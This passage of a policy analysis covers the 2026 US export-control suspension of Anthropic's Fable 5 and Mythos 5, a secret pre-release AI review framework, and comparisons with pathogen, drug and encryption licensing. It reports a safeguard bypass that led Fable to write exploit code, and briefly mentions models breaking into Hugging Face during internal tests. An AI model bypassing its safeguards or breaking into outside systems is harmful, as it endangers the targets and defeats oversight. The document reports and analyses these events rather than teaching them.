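Section 3(c) adds that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An analysis in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order cites none. But the clause limits only what the order itself authorises. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including export controls.

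The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three weaknesses in the voluntary design: major developers might decline to take part, the review might be too short to find the risks, and a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days, which lobbying cut to 30.

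### Eighteen days of export controls

Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it suspended access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit group later filed in a lawsuit over the government's secrecy. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

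On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly reversed the order, writing that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government has not published the list, but Chatham House reports that every organisation on it was American.

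Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. So for a few days, selected organisations could use the version with fewer filters while the public could not use the version with more. This is reasonable if the danger lies mainly in who uses a model, but it also meant that the filters Anthropic had built to make the model safe for public use did not get the public access to it.

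Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote in his letter that he lifted them after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, deal with them and cooperate with the government, according to DW, citing Reuters. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported this to the White House. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had something to lose by giving the warning.

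David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, made the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. In his view, the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety, and the export order was the last resort.

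Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything.

Anthropic's first account was too mild because it mentioned only finding and fixing flaws. The company later acknowledged that Fable had also written code to exploit one of them. This gives Sacks's version some support, but not much, since Anthropic then got the same result from eight other models, one of them small. Anthropic's statement also doesn't address whether officials had asked it to withdraw Fable before the letter came.

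The government may have had another reason for the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. The report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it. If the report is true, the argument over Amazon's findings addresses only part of the reason for the order.

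Hoefer says a government could test either whether a model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools, or only whether it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence works only under the first test. Hoefer thinks the second deserves more respect than it gets, because a government that waits for proof may act after the ability has spread. The second test is also much easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do.

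The government's conduct doesn't fit either test well. The first test gave no reason to withdraw Fable if it added little. Under the second, the ability alone was enough, so GPT-5.5 should have been withdrawn too. But Rozenshtein notes reports that the administration had no plans for similar controls on comparable models.

### Export law, step by step

Commerce did not publish the legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein concluded that it was most likely the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The later letters support his conclusion, because they use the wording of those rules to lift a licence requirement.

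1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports of goods, software and technology that could harm national security. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the EAR.
2. The EAR defines technology broadly, as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, among other things. An email can be an export.
3. An exporter normally finds out whether it needs a licence by looking up the item on a public list. The bureau can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company at once and without public comment. It had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.
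4. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A chip engineer in Texas who shows a controlled design to an Indian colleague at the next desk has exported it to India. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign for this purpose.

A letter and the deemed-export rule together let Commerce require a licence for access by a foreign user in Berlin, a foreign student in Boston or a foreign researcher on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could in principle have applied for licences, but a company can't in practice apply for one for every foreign user, so the requirement worked as a ban.

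Export controls have covered software for decades, and the disputes over encryption in the 1990s established that they can apply to code. The Biden administration later added some closed model weights to the control list but left out published ones. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule, while Reddie says the entry remains but is not enforced. No government had used export law to control access to an AI model before June 2026.

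### What did Anthropic export?

The law controls exports of specific items, but a hosted model stays on its servers when someone uses it from abroad. The order's legality therefore depends on what Anthropic was exporting when someone in Berlin typed a question into Fable.

The order is easiest to fit to the law if it controlled the weights, because weights are a file that someone can copy and carry away. Commerce could require a licence before Anthropic sent them to a server abroad or let a foreign employee handle them. But the user in Berlin never receives the weights, so a control on them would have left nearly all customers unaffected. It would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom, Rozenshtein points out, might have been needed to repair the safeguards. This reading also makes the letter of 26 June hard to explain. Mythos and Fable have the same weights, so if the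 weights were the controlled item, there was no reason to free one model from the control and not the other.

Fable's answers do cross the border. An answer that contained what a foreign user needed to build or operate a tool for cyberattacks might count as controlled technology. An unrelated answer, such as a recipe, would not, and the rules generally exempt information that is already public. On this reading, Commerce could forbid Anthropic to send foreigners certain answers, roughly the ones the classifiers were already meant to block. To justify banning every answer, Commerce would have to show that the classifiers failed so often that no lesser restriction would be enough. One narrow bypass is weak evidence for that. The case for a full ban is stronger for Mythos, because its approved users can get help with exploits without needing a bypass.

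One reading is that using a hosted model is itself an export. Each question from a foreigner would then require a licence, whatever the answer contains, and the order would need no further justification. This reading matches the order as Anthropic described it, but it has the weakest support in existing law. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers who use American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. The bill suggests that many lawmakers thought the government lacked this power, though lawmakers sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

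The broad order thus fits the reading with the least legal support, while the better-supported readings would have justified only a narrower order. Commerce lifted the controls before the legal question was settled. Challenging the order in court would not have been easy for Anthropic, because the 2018 act exempts these decisions from the usual public comment procedures and much of the usual court review.

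### A class defined by nationality

Anthropic had information about its users such as their email addresses, payment cards and approximate locations, but none of it establishes citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off an American on holiday in Rome, whom the order allowed, and admitted an Italian at a university in Ohio, whom it didn't. Checking payment cards might not have identified the Italian either, since he could have an American bank card.

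The order was even harder to follow for business customers, because a company that builds a product on Fable has an account with Anthropic but its own customers don't. Anthropic sees requests from the company and can't tell who typed them. To obey the order, every such company would have had to check the nationality of everyone who used its product and block foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such controls.

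Given months rather than ninety minutes, Anthropic could have demanded passports, but some foreigners would still have got through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 million of a model's users are foreign and an identity check wrongly passes one foreigner in a thousand. Then 40,000 foreigners would still have access. A developer might accept that error rate for a class meant to reduce risk, but it is much less acceptable under export law, where a company can face civil penalties for unintentional violations.

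Nationality is also a poor predictor of how someone will use a model. The order would have let an American criminal keep Fable while barring a Canadian nurse and the foreign scientists who work on Claude's safety. A spy service can recruit an American or pay to use an American's account. The rule makes more sense for a blueprint that a foreign engineer might take home than for a service whose provider monitors every request and can close an account.

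Lutnick's letter of 26 June dealt with the problem by defining the access class by organisation. It gave access to named organisations and their foreign employees, so Anthropic only had to know which organisation held an account. Glasswing had worked the same way since April, except that Anthropic had chosen its members.

### GPT-5.6: a request in place of an order

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's first letter easing the controls. It said it was starting with a limited preview for trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements. It also cites an Axios report of 8 July that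 the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed that month.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Ordered a suspension under export law | Asked for a limited preview |
| When | After release | Before release |
| Who had access first | From 26 June, listed US organisations, for Mythos only | About 20 partners |
| When the public got the model | 9 June, and again on 1 July | July, after the government's go-ahead |
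| What OpenAI or Anthropic could have challenged | A written order | Nothing with legal force |

It is unclear how much say the government had in choosing the partners. OpenAI's wording suggests that the company drew up the list and showed it to officials. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the risk-analysis firm Stratfor, describes the partners as vetted by the federal government, and O'Brien's report, cited in the opening section, describes them as approved by the administration. The difference matters because, if officials could strike a name off the list, they had authority over which companies could use the newest model to compete.

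The Center for American Progress, a think tank usually aligned with the Democrats, argues that OpenAI complied partly because of what had just happened to Anthropic. In its view, the export order was a threat to every developer, and the voluntary programme is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion on the day of the preview, calling the result an involuntary system of preapproval.

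This is a plausible inference, though nobody outside OpenAI can know what it would have done without the order. OpenAI may have shared the government's worry about cyberattacks, and a delay of about two weeks is a smaller burden than a fight with a regulator. But the request was harder to challenge than the order. Anthropic could point to a letter, a legal power and a date. A company that agrees to a request has no decision to appeal, and its excluded customers have even less basis for a challenge.

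### The framework that nobody may read

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the final version with a few companies at the White House, and the public knows its contents only through people who heard about those meetings.

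According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies conduct the review. They want a version close to the one the developer plans to release, and they keep it in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. During the 30 days, employees have only limited access.

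*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) takes that to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the rule is unusual, because it would restrict internal use for a month, while state laws mostly require developers to describe it. But the restriction would come late. Staff may have worked with a model for months by the time it is nearly ready for release, and the models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during internal tests.

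The framework does not cover open-weight models, although review before release is most useful for them because nobody can undo the release. The administration may have seen little point in including them, since Chinese developers would not submit theirs and American open models are often less advanced.

Some smaller developers complained to Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Newcomers have to guess at rules that some large companies have read and can prepare their models to meet.

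The framework doesn't appear to move responsibility for harm to the government. The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States, and federal law protects many policy decisions by officials from damages claims. If officials clear a model and a criminal then uses it to shut down a hospital, the victims would probably still have to sue the criminal, the developer or both.

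### Gold Eagle

The executive order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. It collects reports from different industries and decides which flaws are most urgent. The order also calls for it to coordinate scanning, which Glasswing showed maintainers badly need, so that several AI models don't search the same program and send in the same report.

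According to Protect Democracy, the White House has not disclosed which companies take part in the clearinghouse, on what terms, or its legal basis. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that share information about threats some protection from lawsuits, but that protection was due to expire on 30 September. A senior official admitted at the launch that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. In August the Senate voted to extend the protection only to 11 December 2026, while the House passed a stopgap budget with no extension. Even under the Senate's version, the clearinghouse would have depended on another vote that December.

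### Requests for the rules

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds. The group sued on 1 September. Officials had conceded that the framework was unclassified, but one told reporters that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

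The suit seemed to work at first. In mid-September the government released 132 pages, though these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides also reached an agreement that month on producing documents. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office declined to hand over the key documents at the end of October. The office withheld all 30 of its records on the framework, citing national security among other grounds, according to Reed (2026) in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*. So when December began, the administration was reviewing the most advanced closed models under rules it had still not published.

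### The case for government control

A government can know things a developer doesn't. If an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service has gained access to a model, it may be unable to tell the company how it knows. Companies also have a financial reason to play down faults in a new product. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

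Another argument is that officials need to be able to act quickly, because a mistaken suspension of a hosted model can be reversed but an attack on a power grid can't. Suppose, using invented figures, that switching off a model costs its users and developer $50 million a day and that the attack officials fear would cost $10 billion. A one-day suspension is worthwhile if it has at least a 0.5% chance of preventing the attack. An 18-day suspension would cost $900 million, so the chance would have to be at least 9%.

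A government with alarming but uncertain evidence can therefore defend a short pause fairly easily. Each further day needs better evidence, and after a week or so officials should have had time to collect it. The case for a suspension depends on the chance that it prevents the attack. If attackers can do the same thing with eight other models, that chance may be close to zero, however dangerous the ability is. The disagreement over Amazon's findings therefore affected whether the suspension was justified as well as reputations, and even a partial account of the evidence would have been very useful.

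### Secrecy and favouritism

A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them, and an attacker who knew the threshold would learn which abilities the government fears. These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they don't justify keeping the procedure secret. Banks know what their examiners look for, and drug companies know what evidence a regulator wants, though neither knows every question in advance.

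Two days before the export order, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told a testing body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing its findings on leading models. A public comparison of Fable with its rivals might have shown whether the order was proportionate.

The administration had given people reasons to suspect favouritism in deciding who got access. It was already fighting Anthropic in court over military use of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but because the list is unpublished, nobody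 outside the process could tell if it had.

The treatment of OpenAI is evidence both for and against the view that the administration was pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. A plain vendetta would not have delayed GPT-5.6 as well, and Commerce restored access to Fable within three weeks. But the government made a request of OpenAI before its launch, whereas it ordered Anthropic to act after its launch and gave it ninety minutes to comply. Sacks's claim that Anthropic had refused an earlier request would explain the difference if true, and the administration could support it by publishing the correspondence.

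Criticism of the order did not follow party lines. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". Others put some of the blame on Anthropic. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had brought it on himself by spreading fear about AI, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. LeCun has a point about the politics, since a company that describes its product as a danger to national security can expect the government to listen, but that doesn't make this order well founded.

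### Allies

The order applied equally to a British safety tester and a Chinese intelligence officer, because both were foreign nationals. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order as Anthropic described it made no exception for such organizations. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered access in early June, and the EU lost it within days.

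One week before the order, the president signed a memorandum on AI in national security that requires US agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. Just Security notes that the government then made Anthropic do this to allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling", given that the same administration had loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China.

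There is a case for keeping the first group small and domestic, because each additional government brings more staff, contractors and passwords, and so more ways for access to leak. American officials can also inspect an American bank's security more easily than a foreign ministry's. These are reasons to vet allies before admitting them, but poor reasons to remove allies that already had access, particularly when the work is defensive. If a German engineer finds a flaw in widely used software, repairing it protects American companies too.

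Cutting off allies also reduces the number of people who can judge the danger. Chatham House argues that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would rely on in an international crisis. In June, the G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for advanced models, but this would leave the excluded countries further behind.

Allies have since had little information to plan with. When the framework was finished, it was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unanswered whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The former French interior minister Bruno Retailleau wrote in June that a nation dependent on others for its technology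 could be "unplugged overnight". A government that takes this risk seriously may keep a weaker model on its own computers in case it loses access to the stronger one.

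## Dangerous pathogens and controlled drugs: licensing people, places and purposes

The rules an American laboratory must follow to work with anthrax or Ebola are public, unlike the government's secret rules for reviewing AI models. The Federal Select Agent Program licenses the possession, use and transfer of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together. At the end of 2024, the program had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people, according to its annual report for that year.

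### How the rules came about

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. No law prohibited this. The supplier required customers to run a laboratory, so Harris faxed false details on a forged letterhead and gave his home address. Staff became suspicious only when he called to complain about the delivery and described his planned experiments. Police found the vials unopened in his car. Morse (2015), who co-chaired the government committee that proposed a remedy, recounts the case in *Pathogen Security*. A 1996 law led to rules requiring laboratories to register before sending or receiving a listed agent.

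Those rules covered transfers but not possession. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores, which infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain, but the list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had not shipped or received the strain since April 1997 did not have to register. The PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain people from handling select agents. It also set a prison term of up to ten years for possessing any biological agent without a peaceful purpose. A 2002 law required everyone who held a select agent to register and allowed the government to inspect them.

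### From application to first shipment

Suppose a university laboratory wants to test new antibiotics on the plague bacterium. The university first appoints a responsible official, who must have authority to act for the whole institution and answers for its compliance. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official User Manual* allows only one at a time, with an approved alternate for absences. (OpenAI's programme for biologists also asks for a named person responsible for safety.)

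The official submits an application that lists the rooms, the agents, the people who will have access and the work they will do. Approval is tied to that work, so a laboratory that changes its research aims needs an amendment. In 2024 the programme approved 551 changes to existing work objectives or their supporting documents.

The FBI then checks each person. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, the programme gives each applicant an identifying number, and the applicant completes an FBI form. The responsible official signs the form, and the university sends it to the FBI with two fingerprint cards. The FBI searches its records for legal bars such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or being in the country illegally. Unlike the export order of June 2026, the law allows foreign scientists to qualify, except nationals of states that sponsor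 terrorism who are not permanent US residents. The programme makes the final decision, and approval lasts three years. In 2024 it granted 4,210 approvals and turned down 18 people, four of whom appealed and lost.

Inspectors next visit the laboratory to check that it matches the application. They look for more than they would with most agents because plague is a Tier 1 agent, one of those with the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm. The laboratory needs three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and a known response time for whoever answers it. It must screen visitors, assess the suitability of staff before and during their access, and brief them every year on how to recognise a colleague who may be a threat. President Obama ordered this extra tier in 2010, after a federal advisory board criticised applying the same controls to very different agents.

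The laboratory receives a certificate once it meets every requirement, which can take years. The programme approved seven applications for new registrations in 2024, but only one had arrived that year, and one dated from 2019.

The laboratory and the supplier must still ask the programme to authorise the transfer, and the supplier may ship the bacteria only after approval. When the vials arrive, the laboratory adds them to its inventory. It needs separate permission for any experiment that would deliberately give the bacteria an antibiotic resistance they are not known to acquire naturally, if that resistance could make plague harder to control.

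### Inspection and withdrawal

The programme made 196 inspections in 2024 and may inspect without notice. An organisation with serious failings normally has 30 days to correct them, or can agree to a longer plan under close supervision. Otherwise, the programme may suspend all or part of the organisation's registration, or revoke it. The programme can also refer cases for civil penalties, which the 2002 law originally capped at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation.

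An organisation that gives up its registration must prove that it has destroyed its agents or transferred them to another registered organisation. Three did so in 2024. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations that year, and it presents this as a sign of good compliance. It might also reflect lenient enforcement, and the annual report alone can't settle this, because the agency that wrote it also does the inspecting.

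### Losses, exposures and an insider

In 2024 the programme received nine reports of lost agents and none of theft. Eight of the losses involved record-keeping problems, such as failing to note that someone had used or destroyed a sample, and the organisation recovered the ninth. Morse reports one confirmed loss and no reported thefts in 3,412 transfers between 2004 and 2010. This record is good, but it is weak evidence about theft, because a thief could take a trace of a living culture and grow more elsewhere, leaving every vial in place.

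Accidental exposure is much more common. Of the 273 releases reported in 2024, which include needlesticks and spills, 190 came from unregistered organisations. Their staff made up 876 of the 945 people who received medical follow-up, none of whom fell ill. A hospital laboratory may handle a patient's sample for days before discovering what it contains, and licensing can't do much about that.

The Justice Department concluded that an Army scientist at Fort Detrick in Maryland had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, and a later National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the department was right, the attacker had legitimate access and the skill to use it. *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents* (2026) cites the case as a reason for rigorous background checks,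 training and codes of conduct. But a records check finds only people who already have a record. The continuing assessments for Tier 1 staff address the risk from insiders more directly, though they depend on people noticing and reporting a change in a colleague.

### Weak strains, small amounts and dead spores

A laboratory can apply to exclude a weakened strain of a listed agent from the rules by showing that it no longer poses a severe threat. If the programme agrees, it publishes the exclusion so that others can use the strain too. Under the federal regulation (eCFR, *HHS select agents and toxins*), the rules apply again if anyone restores the strain's virulence. In 2024 the programme received one new exclusion request, for an African swine fever virus with a deleted gene, and refused it.

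Small amounts of toxins are exempt from registration. A principal investigator may control up to 1 mg of botulinum neurotoxin, 500 mg of tetrodotoxin (the pufferfish poison) or 1,000 mg of ricin at any one time. The limit applies to each investigator, so ten investigators in one building could hold ten times as much. Anyone who passes on an exempt amount must record who received it and what legitimate need they gave, and must report suspicious activity. The CDC can inspect those records without notice. Living agents have no comparable exemption because a laboratory can grow a large amount from a very small one.

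Dead agents are also exempt, and this exemption failed at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. In May 2015 a commercial laboratory found live anthrax in a sample that Dugway had supplied as dead. Dugway had irradiated the spores, but some survived and its tests missed them. Over about a decade, such samples had reached scores of laboratories in the United States and abroad without the approvals and precautions that live anthrax requires, because Dugway classed them as dead. The regulation now exempts dead agents only if they have been through a validated procedure and a test for survivors, or if the government specifically decides to exempt them. A developer that weakens a dangerous model for wider release relies on the same kind of evidence, and its tests may also miss an ability that remains.

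### What the rules cost

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent. Morse gives the number of papers per $1 million of research funding:

| Research on | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
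|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research became more expensive even where the laws did not apply. After dividing by the increase for the control, there is still a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. The laws probably caused only part of this rise. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the expense of animal experiments under high containment. Funding also grew after the 2001 attacks, and some of the new money may have gone into work that produced few papers.

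The field did not shrink either. Dias and colleagues found more papers, more new authors and more institutions working together after 2002, although authors also left the field faster. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades. But in a later survey, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules.

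A more basic objection is that many select agents occur in nature, and someone with some training could isolate them without getting them from a laboratory. The rules are most useful for agents such as smallpox that no longer circulate. *Trimming tiers* (2025) calls for experiments that would give the government evidence it could use to reduce the risk of listed agents.

### One molecule with two legal statuses

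US law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I has the strictest controls and is for drugs with no accepted medical use. Gamma-hydroxybutyric acid (GHB) is a sedative that people have used to get high and to commit sexual assaults. By 2000 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had documented 65 related deaths. But researchers were testing GHB as a treatment for cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle control in people with narcolepsy. Congress therefore told the DEA to treat the drug differently depending on who had it and why, as DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2000) explains.

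| Form of the drug | Schedule | Storage rules for makers and distributors | Criminal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHB in general | I | Schedule I | Schedule I |
| GHB in authorised trials | I | Schedule III | Schedule I |
| Approved medicine containing GHB | III | Schedule III | Schedule I |

The health department had argued that none of the reported abuse involved GHB from an authorised study. Anyone could make the drug from cheap, easily available materials, so abusers had little reason to steal it from a trial. Tight storage rules for researchers would therefore have prevented little harm. As the last column shows, anyone who sells the medicine illegally still faces Schedule I penalties, so the lighter schedule does not help criminals.

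The medicine, sodium oxybate, went on sale in 2002 under the brand name Xyrem. It reaches patients through a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety programme that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require for a risky drug. FDA's *Xyrem (sodium oxybate) Information* describes the controls. Only a certified prescriber can enrol a patient. A certified pharmacy checks that the prescriber and patient are enrolled and that the patient has no overlapping prescription, then ships the drug directly to the patient. Ordinary pharmacies do not stock it. The first shipment covers up to one month and later shipments up to three. The pharmacy or the prescriber can remove a patient from the programme.

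When the FDA approved a generic version of Xyrem in 2017, it allowed the generic a separate programme but required the two programmes to exchange information. Before shipping the generic, a pharmacy must check with the Xyrem programme whether the patient has an overlapping prescription there and whether that programme has removed the patient or the prescriber for suspected abuse. AI developers have no such duty, but they could warn each other about removed testers without changing their models. Anyone wrongly named in a warning would then need a way to correct it.

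Like an AI developer's verification programme, a REMS is run by a company that also sells the product, but the company needs the regulator's agreement to change it. In 2025 the FDA formally reviewed even editorial changes to Xyrem's prescription and enrolment forms. Such a system can be hard to run even with official approval. An FDA memo records about seven years of discussions and disagreements with the manufacturer, Jazz, over the Xyrem programme.

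### Clozapine and the end of a restriction

Clozapine treats schizophrenia in people whom other drugs have not helped. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that may lead to fatal infections. Under its REMS, doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and patients' blood counts had to be reported to the programme before a pharmacy could dispense the drug.

According to the FDA's *Information on Clozapine*, the agency began a thorough review in 2023 to find out whether the danger had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and how often they tested patients' blood. The agency's studies covered 20 years of data from several health systems. In November 2024 most of its outside advisers concluded that the compulsory paperwork and training were no longer necessary. Patients and carers also told them that the programme sometimes kept people from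 getting the drug. The agency stopped expecting compliance with the programme on 24 February 2025 and formally removed it on 13 June.

FDA (2025) found that the drug's risk of neutropenia never reaches zero, and it still recommends regular blood tests. But it decided that the label and a patient guide were now enough to manage the risk, because doctors knew the danger much better than in 1989. A regulator can therefore open an access class while a risk remains, if it can show that a lighter measure controls that risk well enough.

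AI developers could use the same questions to review a filter, but they would rarely have evidence this good. A blood test can detect neutropenia, and thousands of patients have taken clozapine for years. Catastrophic misuse is rare and may go undetected. Even if every theft had been detected, zero thefts in 3,412 transfers would be statistically compatible with a true rate of about one in 1,100. At the 2024 volume of approved transfers, that would mean a theft roughly every five years, which might be unacceptable for a pathogen that could start an epidemic.

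### Applying this to hosted models

Pathogen licensing depends on physical custody. An inspector can visit a freezer, test its alarm and compare its contents with a list. The user of a hosted AI model holds nothing to inspect, but the developer can see each request as it arrives, which is better surveillance than an annual inspection. The developer can also end access by closing an account, which is much easier than proving that a laboratory has destroyed its cultures. The weakness is that the developer both holds the model and supervises its use, whereas a university that stores plague bacteria answers to a separate inspector. Licensing places would make more sense for the few data centres that store the weights than for the many offices that use the model.

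Counting stock works less well for AI models than for drugs. The DEA sets quotas for GHB and requires inventories, records and order forms, so missing drugs should show up in the records. A thief can copy model weights without removing the original, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the theft. Because weights can be copied, they are more like a living culture than a toxin, and a small-quantity exemption for them would make no sense. A developer can count requests, but one answer may be enough to cause serious harm, so limits on quantity would help mainly against distillation, which requires many answers.

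Statutory authority could carry over completely to AI, because it doesn't depend on what the law controls. The select agent laws let officials inspect private laboratories and prosecute people who hold agents illegally. If a laboratory asks to have a weakened strain excluded from the regulation and is refused, it is also entitled to ask for reconsideration and to receive written reasons. A company that loses access to Mythos has only its contract, under which Anthropic alone decides whether the company broke the rules.

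Licensing would have to be faster for AI. An application that takes five years would outlast many generations of models, and Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months. One possible solution is to vet people as the programme does, with an FBI check that lasts three years and can support access at several institutions. A similar check for security testers could cover successive models from every developer, and each developer would still decide what its own models may do.

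## Encryption and satellite navigation: a strong version for some and a weak one for the rest

In the 1990s the United States let almost anyone use encryption and satellite navigation, but most people got a deliberately weakened version. Pathogen licensing, by contrast, denies all access to anyone without permission. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but usually had to weaken the products they sold abroad. The Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite navigation network, gave the public a signal with an added error that military receivers could remove. In 2000 the government dropped most of the encryption limits and switched off the GPS error.

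### Forty bits abroad

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s its users were almost all military, and US law classed it as a munition. An exporter needed a State Department licence that named the product and the customer. By the 1990s banks and online shops needed encryption too, and getting a licence could take weeks or months.

The government had a serious reason for keeping the controls. American agencies learn about foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers by intercepting their messages, which strong encryption would make unreadable. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study for Congress, identifies two main purposes of the controls, which were to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let officials inspect and influence commercial products that companies had to show the government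 before exporting. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose much of their ability to listen in, so the later spread of strong encryption doesn't show that the controls failed. A fair test would look at what the agencies learned during the delay, but those records are secret.

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000). But products made only for banking could have encryption of any strength, and American-controlled firms abroad could generally get a licence to use strong encryption themselves.

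### The arithmetic of keys

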